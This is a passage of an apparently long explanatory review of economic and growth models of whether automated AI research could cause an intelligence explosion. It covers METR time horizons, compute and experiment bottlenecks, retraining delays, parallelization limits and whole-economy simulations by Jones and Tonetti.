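Capability is hard to measure because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far each is automated, but it has released only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a system completes half the time, as in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

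Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The automated share of research is then the share of research hours that people would spend on tasks shorter than the horizon. To calculate that share from the horizon, we need to know how research hours are spread over short and long tasks.

Here Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail, so the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), where k is the tail index. A high k means that very long tasks account for little of the work. Fitting the curve to METR's tasks that take people more than four hours gives a k of 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining work, leaving people with 2^(−1.31), or 40%, of it.

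Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. An explosion on fixed hardware would not have that additional computing power, and software alone would double the horizon every 285 days. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling on research would then double about 4.3 times a year. Research staff at the leading companies doubled about 1.25 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives capability returns of 3.45.

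The efficiency returns come from the same kind of division. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast software efficiency improves and gets a 2.5-fold improvement a year, or 1.33 doublings, which is barely faster than staff growth.

### An explosion in half of the simulations

Every one of these inputs is uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from plausible ranges and checked both conditions each time.

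| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

In 37% of draws, AI capability improved quickly enough for an explosion in the model but efficiency did not, while in 7% only efficiency improved quickly enough. Efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of draws. At the central estimates, reducing the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion.

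The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Tadepalli calculates that learning it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

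The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli says that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Different choices would change it a lot. For example, one of the four efficiency estimates counts only improvements that help at any scale of computing, and puts progress at just 9% a year. Using that estimate alone would give efficiency returns of 0.10. Leaving it out would raise them to 1.26, and about 70% of draws would then meet the efficiency condition. Tadepalli gives it a weight of one sixth, which is a reasonable compromise based on judgment rather than measurement.

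### How solid is the capability estimate?

The finding that efficiency is the bottleneck depends on high capability returns, which are estimated from little data. A Pareto tail has the same index wherever the fit begins, but the index for METR's tasks is 1.31 for tasks above four hours, 0.73 above two hours and 0.52 above one hour. The tail could still be Pareto above four hours, but only 15 tasks are that long, and the longest took 18.5 hours.

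METR's suite includes longer tasks, but people have rarely finished them under test conditions. Of 31 tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more, only five have a measured length, and Tadepalli leaves out the others. Leaving out long tasks makes the tail look thinner than it is, so the estimate of k is probably too high. The suite has no research projects that take months.

If k is 0.52, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4, which still meets the condition. But GDPval, a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, suggests that k could be even lower. Tadepalli gets an index of 1.34 from it by counting tasks, because the published data don't allow weighting by hours. In an exact Pareto distribution, weighting by hours lowers the index by one, since long tasks contain more hours. GDPval's figure would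 then correspond to a k of 0.34 and capability returns of 0.9. This is weak evidence about AI research, because most of the occupations have little to do with it and the fit depends heavily on a single 605-hour task, but it gives some reason to doubt that capability is safely above the threshold.

The tasks may also be unlike research. METR scores its tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16, and the average is 3.2, with none above 8. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas a researcher often has to work out what the goal should be. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading systems of 2025 were, and that their topics were public, so a company could improve its score without meaning to. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises the more basic question of whether hours are a sensible unit of difficulty at all, since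 discovering the laws of electromagnetism was hard in a way that a long programming job is not.

The calculation depends only on how fast the horizon grows, and the horizons for 50% and 80% success have grown at the same rate, although the 80% horizon is shorter. This makes it less of a problem that a system that fails half the time has hardly automated a task.

Tadepalli also draws the inputs independently of one another, although a burst of progress in algorithms would probably raise both efficiency and the time horizon. This assumption matters little, because if one condition holds in 56% of draws and the other in 85%, both hold in between 41% and 56% of draws, however the two are related.

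Leaving out experiments matters more. The model uses computing power only to run automated researchers. Counting the computing power used for experiments as part of past research effort lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80.

### Ideas out of reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from the same distinction but reach a different conclusion about which kind of progress matters. They compare research to picking apples. People can reach the whole tree, while a robot works quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. If AI can reach a fraction q of the ideas, the share still unpicked is

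q e^(−H−M) + (1−q) e^(−H)

where H and M are the amounts of human and machine search. Machine search appears only in the first term. Suppose that q is one half. One unit of human search leaves 37% of the ideas unpicked, and two units leave 14%. One unit of machine search leaves 68%, two leave 57%, and even an unlimited amount leaves 50%. So one agent may be worth as much as one person without two agents being worth two people, because the second agent searches the same low branches as the first.

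A laboratory should therefore use agents first and then go back to people. If machine search costs a tenth as much as human search and q is one half, the laboratory should fund agents until they have found 89% of the ideas within their reach, and only people after that. Each new AI model brings a one-time jump, after which human research continues at the same proportional rate as before. In the simple model, by contrast, a larger machine workforce speeds up progress for as long as it keeps working.

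The evidence for this pattern comes mostly from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human invention, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two of the contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each by applying standard programming tricks. In a similar project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut training time by 11% on code he had already tuned by hand. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the contribution of agents at that time was equivalent to between a week and a month of professional work.

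METR (2026) has since proposed a measure for this, the expenditure horizon. It is roughly the budget beyond which a person would achieve more than an agent for the same money. The Decoder reports that the best agents reached a few thousand dollars on NanoGPT, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest. But the newest models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and several stronger ones have come out since. The apple-picking model predicts that stronger AI models will reach higher branches, so these results are weak evidence of where the limit is now.

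Cunningham and Shetty also consider a case where the apples (ideas) make the robot taller (more capable). Suppose a robot that is one unit taller than the last can reach 0.4 units of new ideas, and each unit of ideas makes the next robot two units taller. The next robot then gains only 0.8 units of height, and the gains keep shrinking. If the robot can reach 0.6 units of new ideas instead, the next one gains 1.2 units, and the gains keep growing. Progress without human help thus depends on how many ideas lie just above the robot's current reach. Acceleration could stop at a height where there are no new ideas and resume if people found a way past that gap.

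In this model capability alone can cause an explosion, but not in Tadepalli's, because Cunningham and Shetty assume there are always enough robots to pick everything within reach, so efficiency never becomes scarce. Which assumption is better depends on how far ahead we look. A company with machine labour worth a thousand times its staff, but with only half its tasks automated, would gain almost nothing from doubling its machine labour again. Raising the automated share to 90% would multiply its research 23-fold. Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run. Over the next year or two, the bottleneck could well be capability, even if efficiency determines whether an explosion can continue.

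### How many copies is a better model worth?

Cunningham and colleagues compare how much a more capable model speeds up research with the speedup needed for self-sustaining progress, without modelling individual tasks or ideas. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that r is about 1 and that doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%.

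The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

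Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is probably an overestimate, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. In a summary published by METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They name the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

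One way to estimate that link is to set an exchange rate between the quality of a model and the number of copies. Cunningham and colleagues draw on a 2023 study of how far extra computing power for running a model can make up for less training. The study implies that one point on the index is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. At that rate, about 11 to 120 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would equal one copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. As in the example of the first-year students, this assumes that enough copies of an old model can always replace a new one. The rate may hold for small differences between models, but there is little reason to trust it across a gap this large.

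Even if it does hold, the condition is hard to meet. A more capable model makes only the AI part of research more productive, so the overall effect depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI, which no AI company publishes. With the most favourable exchange rate, that share would have to be at least half for each point to add 15%.

Better AI models may also differ from older ones in ways that no exchange rate captures. Ord points out that a growth model in which only efficiency improves describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers multiplies while each stays as clever as before, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards such growth models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent and would presumably do whichever helped more. That is right if AI can do every research task from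 the start, as these growth models assume. If it can't, a labour explosion may stall at the tasks that still need humans, and the lower bound is too high.

Tadepalli's model only partly fills this gap. Its measure of capability covers only tasks that people can do, so it cannot exceed 100%. If an AI system became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would represent this as greater efficiency at that task, which treats one brilliant choice as equivalent to many mediocre ones.

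## Limits from experiments, training time and parallel work

Even if AI could do every research task, a company would still need computing power for experiments and for training its next model. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from the computing power that runs the automated researchers. On fixed hardware, better software multiplies the number of automated researchers, but it may not multiply the number of useful experiments. A new model also cannot help until the company has trained it. Some research steps have to wait for earlier ones, however many researchers are available.

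### Can thinking replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research effort R as a combination of cognitive labour and computing power for experiments. In their model σ is the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs. Once AI can replace human researchers, labour grows with software efficiency while the computing power for experiments stays the same. Whether progress explodes then depends on σ:

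| σ | Condition for an explosion on fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ) r > 1, where γ is the weight of computing power |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

When σ is below one, the fixed computing power limits research effort. Near that limit, the growth rate is proportional to 1/A^β, so it falls as long as ideas get harder to find. Progress would accelerate only if ideas got easier to find, in which case a fixed staff of people could also produce explosive growth. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. When σ equals one, r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate, given the weight of two thirds that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI.

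Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimises its costs, σ is the percentage by which it increases computing power per researcher when the relative price of computing power falls by 1%. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated a σ of 2.58. At that value, a company uses six times as much computing power per researcher when the relative price halves. Thinking and computing power would then be good substitutes, and an explosion would need only an r above one.

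But a company with larger models may also need larger experiments. In a second version of the model, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are trials comparable in size to the company's main training runs. These experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers because training runs have grown so much. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

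| Data | σ if computing power is the input | σ if near-frontier experiments are the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the 0.89 estimate drops below one, where their condition rules out an explosion unless ideas get easier to find. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it cannot exclude values below one.

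The largest weakness is that nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power went into experiments. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

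The same assumption makes it hard to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate of σ, yet the estimate changes enormously. But they calculated research computing from training computing, so the two series move together by construction, and the estimate could change even if the first version were correct. In 2026, Chan and colleagues still called the evidence on this bottleneck mixed.

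### Cheaper, smaller and better experiments

Suppose that σ is below one after all. The ceiling on research might still be high enough to allow a long acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much faster software could improve on today's hardware with unlimited thinking, giving thinking and computing power equal weight:

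| σ | Maximum speed compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |

Epoch AI argued that a software explosion would soon fizzle out, based on an estimated σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought replies that a ceiling of six is implausibly low, because it would apply even to trillions of researchers far more intelligent than any person. Its own best guess, a σ between 0.83 and 1, is a judgement based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant thinking.

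The maximum speed also depends on the weights given to thinking and computing power. With Whitfill and Wu's elasticity of 0.89, the formula gives a maximum of about 325 times today's speed if the two weights are equal, but about 30 times if computing power has a weight of two thirds.

Forethought also gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists usually estimate σ from changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion would change the ratio by many powers of ten. Their estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, when firms have had time to reorganise around the plentiful input, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in weeks. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. In a survey cited by Forethought, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster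 progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best in the company instead of the median, and their median answer was six times.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson suggest that better, automated researchers could waste fewer experiments by finding bugs before an experiment starts, concentrating on the most promising ideas, and stopping each experiment as soon as its result is clear. They could also work more on prompting, fine-tuning (short additional training of a finished model) and the software around a model, which usually don't need much computing power.

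Software improvements also reduce the computing power an experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow even when the hardware is fixed. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level.

This reply fails if researchers need near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs, but they also make the largest training run more powerful in the same proportion, so researchers can't run more near-frontier experiments than before.

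Companies can avoid the problem to the extent that small trials predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed gain of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion. It raises the number of useful experiments once, and after that the number is constant again. To keep raising it, AI systems would have to learn from smaller and smaller fractions of a full training run.

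GPT-4 is also a relatively favourable case, because predicting how a known design will perform at a larger size is easier than predicting whether a new design will overtake it. A University of Chicago team found that the advances most useful at large scale also took the most computing power to find and test, as Henry Josephson reported in Epoch AI's newsletter.

Forethought's best answer is that it sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed over the decade to 2025, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. That number fell because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If these experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, so this is good evidence that they were not the only limit. However, the number of researchers and the total computing power both grew rapidly over the same decade, and either could have hidden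 the effect of having fewer large experiments. In an explosion on fixed hardware, the amount of thinking would grow but computing power would not.

How soon the ceiling matters depends on how much thinking there already is. With equal weights, 1,000 times as much thinking speeds up research 32-fold if σ is 1 and about 10-fold if σ is 0.83. With 100,000 times as much, research speeds up 316-fold and 20-fold, respectively. Forethought concludes that computing power is unlikely to block an explosion early on but could well do so later. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone would, within a year, have the same effect as 100,000 times as much computing power for training.

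### Does retraining block an explosion?

Training a leading model takes about three months, and better training methods mostly improve the next model rather than the model used to discover them. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this delay would keep progress from accelerating.

It initially assumes that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, although the number could be as low as two or above ten. In the notation used here, five doublings correspond to λ−β = 0.2, which gives r = 1.25 if λ = 1.

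Now suppose that each cycle has two steps, improving the software and training a new model on it. To double the pace of the cycle, a company has to halve the time each step takes. Five doublings of efficiency halve the time for the software step. A sixth doubling lets the company train an equally capable model with half the computing power, and so in half the time. Doubling the pace therefore takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer but does not stop.

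Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If the pace doubled with every doubling of efficiency, retraining would raise the number of doublings required from one to two.

Forethought also ran a simulation that starts just after a company has trained the first AI system able to do all AI research. At that point in the simulation, software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

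| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 30 days | Retraining, first run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long in the simulation, compared with 20% longer in the simple calculation. The simple calculation assumes that companies have already been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. The simulation assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes one or three months. Retraining therefore delays the explosion more when AI takes over the research more abruptly.

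The simulation probably overstates the delay in one respect. With retraining, computing power is split equally between research and training, while without it, research gets all the computing power. Part of the difference between the columns therefore comes from slower research rather than from waiting for new models.

The simulation understates the delay in another respect. The simulated company keeps training the same model with improving methods, so every improvement starts to help immediately. If it had to train each model from scratch, it would get nothing from a training run until the run ended.

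Both calculations also assume that training can always get shorter. A run that needs half as many operations takes half the time only if the chips can still do as many at once. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could otherwise cause a much longer delay. Ord expects training time to reach some minimum.

However, a company can avoid some of the wait by making a finished model cheaper to run or giving it better tools, neither of which requires a new training run. Eth and Davidson also note that companies choose the three-month length, weighing the benefits of a longer run against those of finishing sooner. Rapid progress would favour shorter runs, because a model that took three months to train might be out of date by the time it was ready.

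### More researchers, but not all at once

A company can use a larger research workforce only if it has enough work that researchers can do at the same time. Forethought's assumption about training is an example of this wider problem.

Growth models use λ to account for researchers who repeat each other's work. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is not enough. Even with a low λ, the standard equation allows arbitrarily fast progress if there are enough researchers.

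Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. They have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. But if 100 engineers could double it in a year, the standard equation with λ at 0.5 implies that about 280 billion could do so in ten minutes. A low λ increases the number of engineers needed for each further speed-up, but the equation sets no limit on how fast progress can be.

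Trammell therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, which is anything that helps researchers divide up their work, do it at the same time, coordinate it and combine the results. Whichever is scarcer, this technology or the research inputs, determines how much effective research gets done. In the robot factory, an accurate simulator of the production line would count as parallelization technology, because engineers could test many changes at once without stopping the line. Trammell's example from AI research is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

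At any given time, the available technology limits how much work can be done in parallel, but that limit can rise. Better robots might eventually rebuild the factory in very little time, though no number of engineers could do so with today's tools.

The consequences for an explosion depend on how fast the limit rises:

- *At least as fast as research inputs.* The usual condition, r > 1, still applies.
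- *More slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier.* Growth still explodes, but later.
- *Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth.* Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

A simple extension of the software model quantifies these cases. Suppose that a 1% rise in software efficiency raises the number of machine researchers by 1% and the number of researchers who can usefully work at once by π%. If π is below one, the limit on parallel work eventually determines the pace of progress, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(πλ−β) instead of A^(λ−β). The condition for an explosion becomes π × r > 1. In the equation, "faster than the technological frontier" means that the limit rises faster than the amount of research needed for each further percentage point of progress.

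With λ = 1 and an r of 1.25, the results are:

| π | Pace of progress in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Doubles with every five doublings of efficiency |
| 0.9 | Doubles with every ten |
| 0.8 | Constant |
| 0.7 | Halves with every ten |

A software explosion therefore still requires an r above one, but that is no longer enough. Existing estimates of r provide little information about π. Trammell thinks that in the past, parallelization technology usually kept up and growth was limited more by a shortage of research inputs. If so, past growth rates can't be used to infer how fast parallelization technology can improve.

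In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill describe a related equation by Trammell. It combines software quality and research effort with an elasticity of substitution below one, so a sudden increase in researchers can speed up progress only up to a limit set by the current software. They add that this makes the model more realistic but harder to estimate.

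### How well could machines work together?

Trammell sees two reasons why AI research cannot all happen at once. The first, which he calls serial depth, is that many computations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but to finish a single experiment sooner it needs faster chips or some other technical advance. It also could not try every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, the storage for all the combinations would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

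The need for coordination also limits parallel work. A million researchers help only if they pursue different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their discoveries.

Machines may be much better than people at working in parallel. New copies of an AI system don't need years of education, and they can start with the same context as the rest of the team and share its code and experimental records. They also presumably won't leave to start a competing company. Trammell expects the switch from human to machine researchers to cause a large one-time increase in the number who can usefully work together.

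Such a rise could postpone the limit for a long time. Suppose a company could at first make use of 1,000 times as many machine researchers as it has, and π is only 0.5. The workforce would not reach the limit until software had become a million times as efficient. But automation would also multiply the workforce, to about 20 million by Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI, and that could close most of the gap between the workforce and the limit on the first day.

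Copies of one model are also too similar at present. Trammell points out that their biases are highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to overcome this eventually, because a neural network is much easier to alter than a human brain. AI teams might then become more varied than human ones.

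Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, and comparing their progress after a fixed time. At some group size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work or spend their effort on coordination. Researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and see how much that group size changes. Fixing the time matters because progress on a longer project would also slow as the easy ideas ran out. METR's expenditure horizon, which also uses NanoGPT, compares what agents and people achieve for the same money, so it does not isolate the effect of adding agents.

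NanoGPT is convenient for testing how well agents coordinate, but it poorly tests the limits that arise when experiments must run in sequence. By March 2026 a complete training run took 1.4 minutes, so agents could try hundreds of ideas a day, one after another. A company whose experiments take weeks would get far fewer sequential attempts, and its limit on parallel work could be much tighter.

### Which limits stop acceleration?

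Training time by itself only delays acceleration, as long as companies can keep shortening it. If it reaches a minimum, progress can still accelerate if each new model brings a larger gain than the last, but it cannot approach infinity in finite time.

A shortage of experiments can stop acceleration on fixed hardware. If σ is below one and ideas get harder to find, progress must eventually slow, whatever r is. Buying more chips would raise the ceiling, but progress would then start to depend on how fast chips can be produced. More chips would not remove a limit on parallel work. That limit can delay an explosion or prevent it, depending on how quickly coordination and the speed of individual experiments improve.

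Even a limit that stops acceleration may allow a large speed-up first. If experiments capped software progress at 30 times its present pace, a company that reached the cap would initially make as much progress in about 12 days as it now makes in a year.

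## What whole-economy models predict

New ideas raise output only once people and machines use them in production, so research that advances thirty times as fast would not make the economy grow thirty times as fast. Economists' models of the whole economy estimate the net effect, with results ranging from growth of 2.5% a year in 2075 to more than 30% a year soon after AI can replace most workers.

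Two estimates from 2024 looked only a decade ahead. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Over ten years, TFP would gain at most 1% by the first estimate and about 7% by the second. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites both estimates and uses the history of automation to look much further ahead.

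### Using a chatbot to date automation

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks and an elasticity of substitution between them (σ) of 0.3, so every task is a weak link that can hold back total output. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task when machines have improved just enough to match people on cost, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task while people hardly do.

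To measure how much automation contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines did in each decade. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector, such as assembling engines or managing the factory, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, the automated share for US private business as a whole was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

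As the list of human tasks shrinks, each remaining task gets more labour. With σ at 0.3, this alone should have raised the productivity of labour by 1.7%/(1−0.3), or 2.4% a year. The actual rise, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, was 2.3%. That leaves nothing for people getting better at their tasks, or for improvements that help people and machines equally. Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. (They assume that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Their reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks which are hard for people are often easy for machines.)

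They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. With σ below one, capital's share of income (42% in 2023) would have fallen to almost zero as machine work became cheaper, so further improvements in machines would hardly have mattered. At least 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

This figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's dates. If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case, but the loss their method could establish would be less than 4%. The loss also depends on σ: it is 57% when σ is 0.1 and 134% when σ is 0.5. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen.

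In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In that version, the freeze eliminated essentially all TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation, and the 87% comes from the March version. The published instructions to ChatGPT also raise doubts. The ones for the car industry refer to the fraction of farms that have automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version.

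### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3. This makes the returns to research, r, equal to 1/3, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy. Research receives a fixed share of output and uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation helps both research and production. New ideas make people slightly better at their tasks and machines much better, which leads to more automation, more output and more research.

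One simulation continues the history of private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | History continues | Whole economy resembles computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
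| Feedback strength | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long run | 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |

In the first simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The results for the first 75 years are almost the same whatever happens to the last human tasks. The table shows the case where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If people keep 3% of the tasks forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If machines take over every task, growth explodes, but not until well into the next century.

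The feedback strength, which Jones and Tonetti write as Φ, is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when total output rises by 1%. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. An extra 1% of output pays for 1% more research, which raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent. In the first simulation, each 1% increase in ideas eventually raises income by 2.85%, so Φ is 0.95. In the second, each 1% increase eventually raises income by about 6.2%, so Φ is 2.06. The share of output that people invest doesn't affect Φ, but it does affect how soon growth speeds up.

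The first simulation is so close to the threshold that a small change in its inputs could move it to the other side. Under Jones and Tonetti's rough formula, which is based on the current pace of automation, Φ would exceed one if machines took over 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7%, and a chatbot can't date automation that precisely. The January version was above the threshold. But crossing it slightly has almost no effect this century. With Φ at 1.05 and initial growth of 2%, the simple equation for a finite-time singularity puts infinite income a thousand years away.

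The same equation predicts the computer-like explosion only 23 years after the start. The full simulation takes about 40 years because the economy first has to automate its weak links. The 2060 date also depends on the whole economy having grown like the computer industry since 2020. US growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, and a later start would mean a later date.

Newer versions use somewhat different numbers. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), label the second simulation "Moore's Law Everywhere" and show growth climbing to 13%. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor's critique of the paper, gives 2040 as the year growth reaches that rate and 0.2 as the newer σ. In the simulation that continues past trends, growth still reaches only about 3% at the last point marked.

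### What would infinite software be worth?

The slides also contain Jones's most striking claim, that infinite software would make the United States only about 2% richer. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so at σ = 0.5 output rises by 2%. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use elsewhere, it rises by only 0.9%. The table shows the same calculation for larger parts of the economy.

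| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Almost everything (95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar example, in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and replacing all of it raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2.

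"Nothing else changes" is a strong condition. It means that if machines do all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it stay idle instead of moving to other work. In the earlier example of goods and services, output doubled only because workers moved into services, so this formula would give no gain. If the freed resources were as productive in the remaining tasks as those already there, the 19% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would become 78%. That is too high for the short run, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician, but 19% is too low for the long run.

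The calculation also assumes that the list of tasks software can do stays fixed. Unlimited software would presumably include programs that run robots, keep accounts and design drugs. The relevant share would then be far more than 2%, and some of the new programs would speed up research. Jones and Tonetti use the calculation as a warm-up for their simulations, which do include these effects. It shows that making one product free need not make everyone rich, but it doesn't estimate what AI that can write any software would do to the economy.

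### The case for growth above 30%

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assume that AI can replace people in most or all work. They call growth explosive if world output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, a threshold that doesn't require a singularity. They use explicit models for two of their three main arguments.

In the first, machines do all the work, so every input is accumulable. Suppose that a 1% increase in all machines raises output by κ%. Growth then keeps accelerating if

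κ + r > 1

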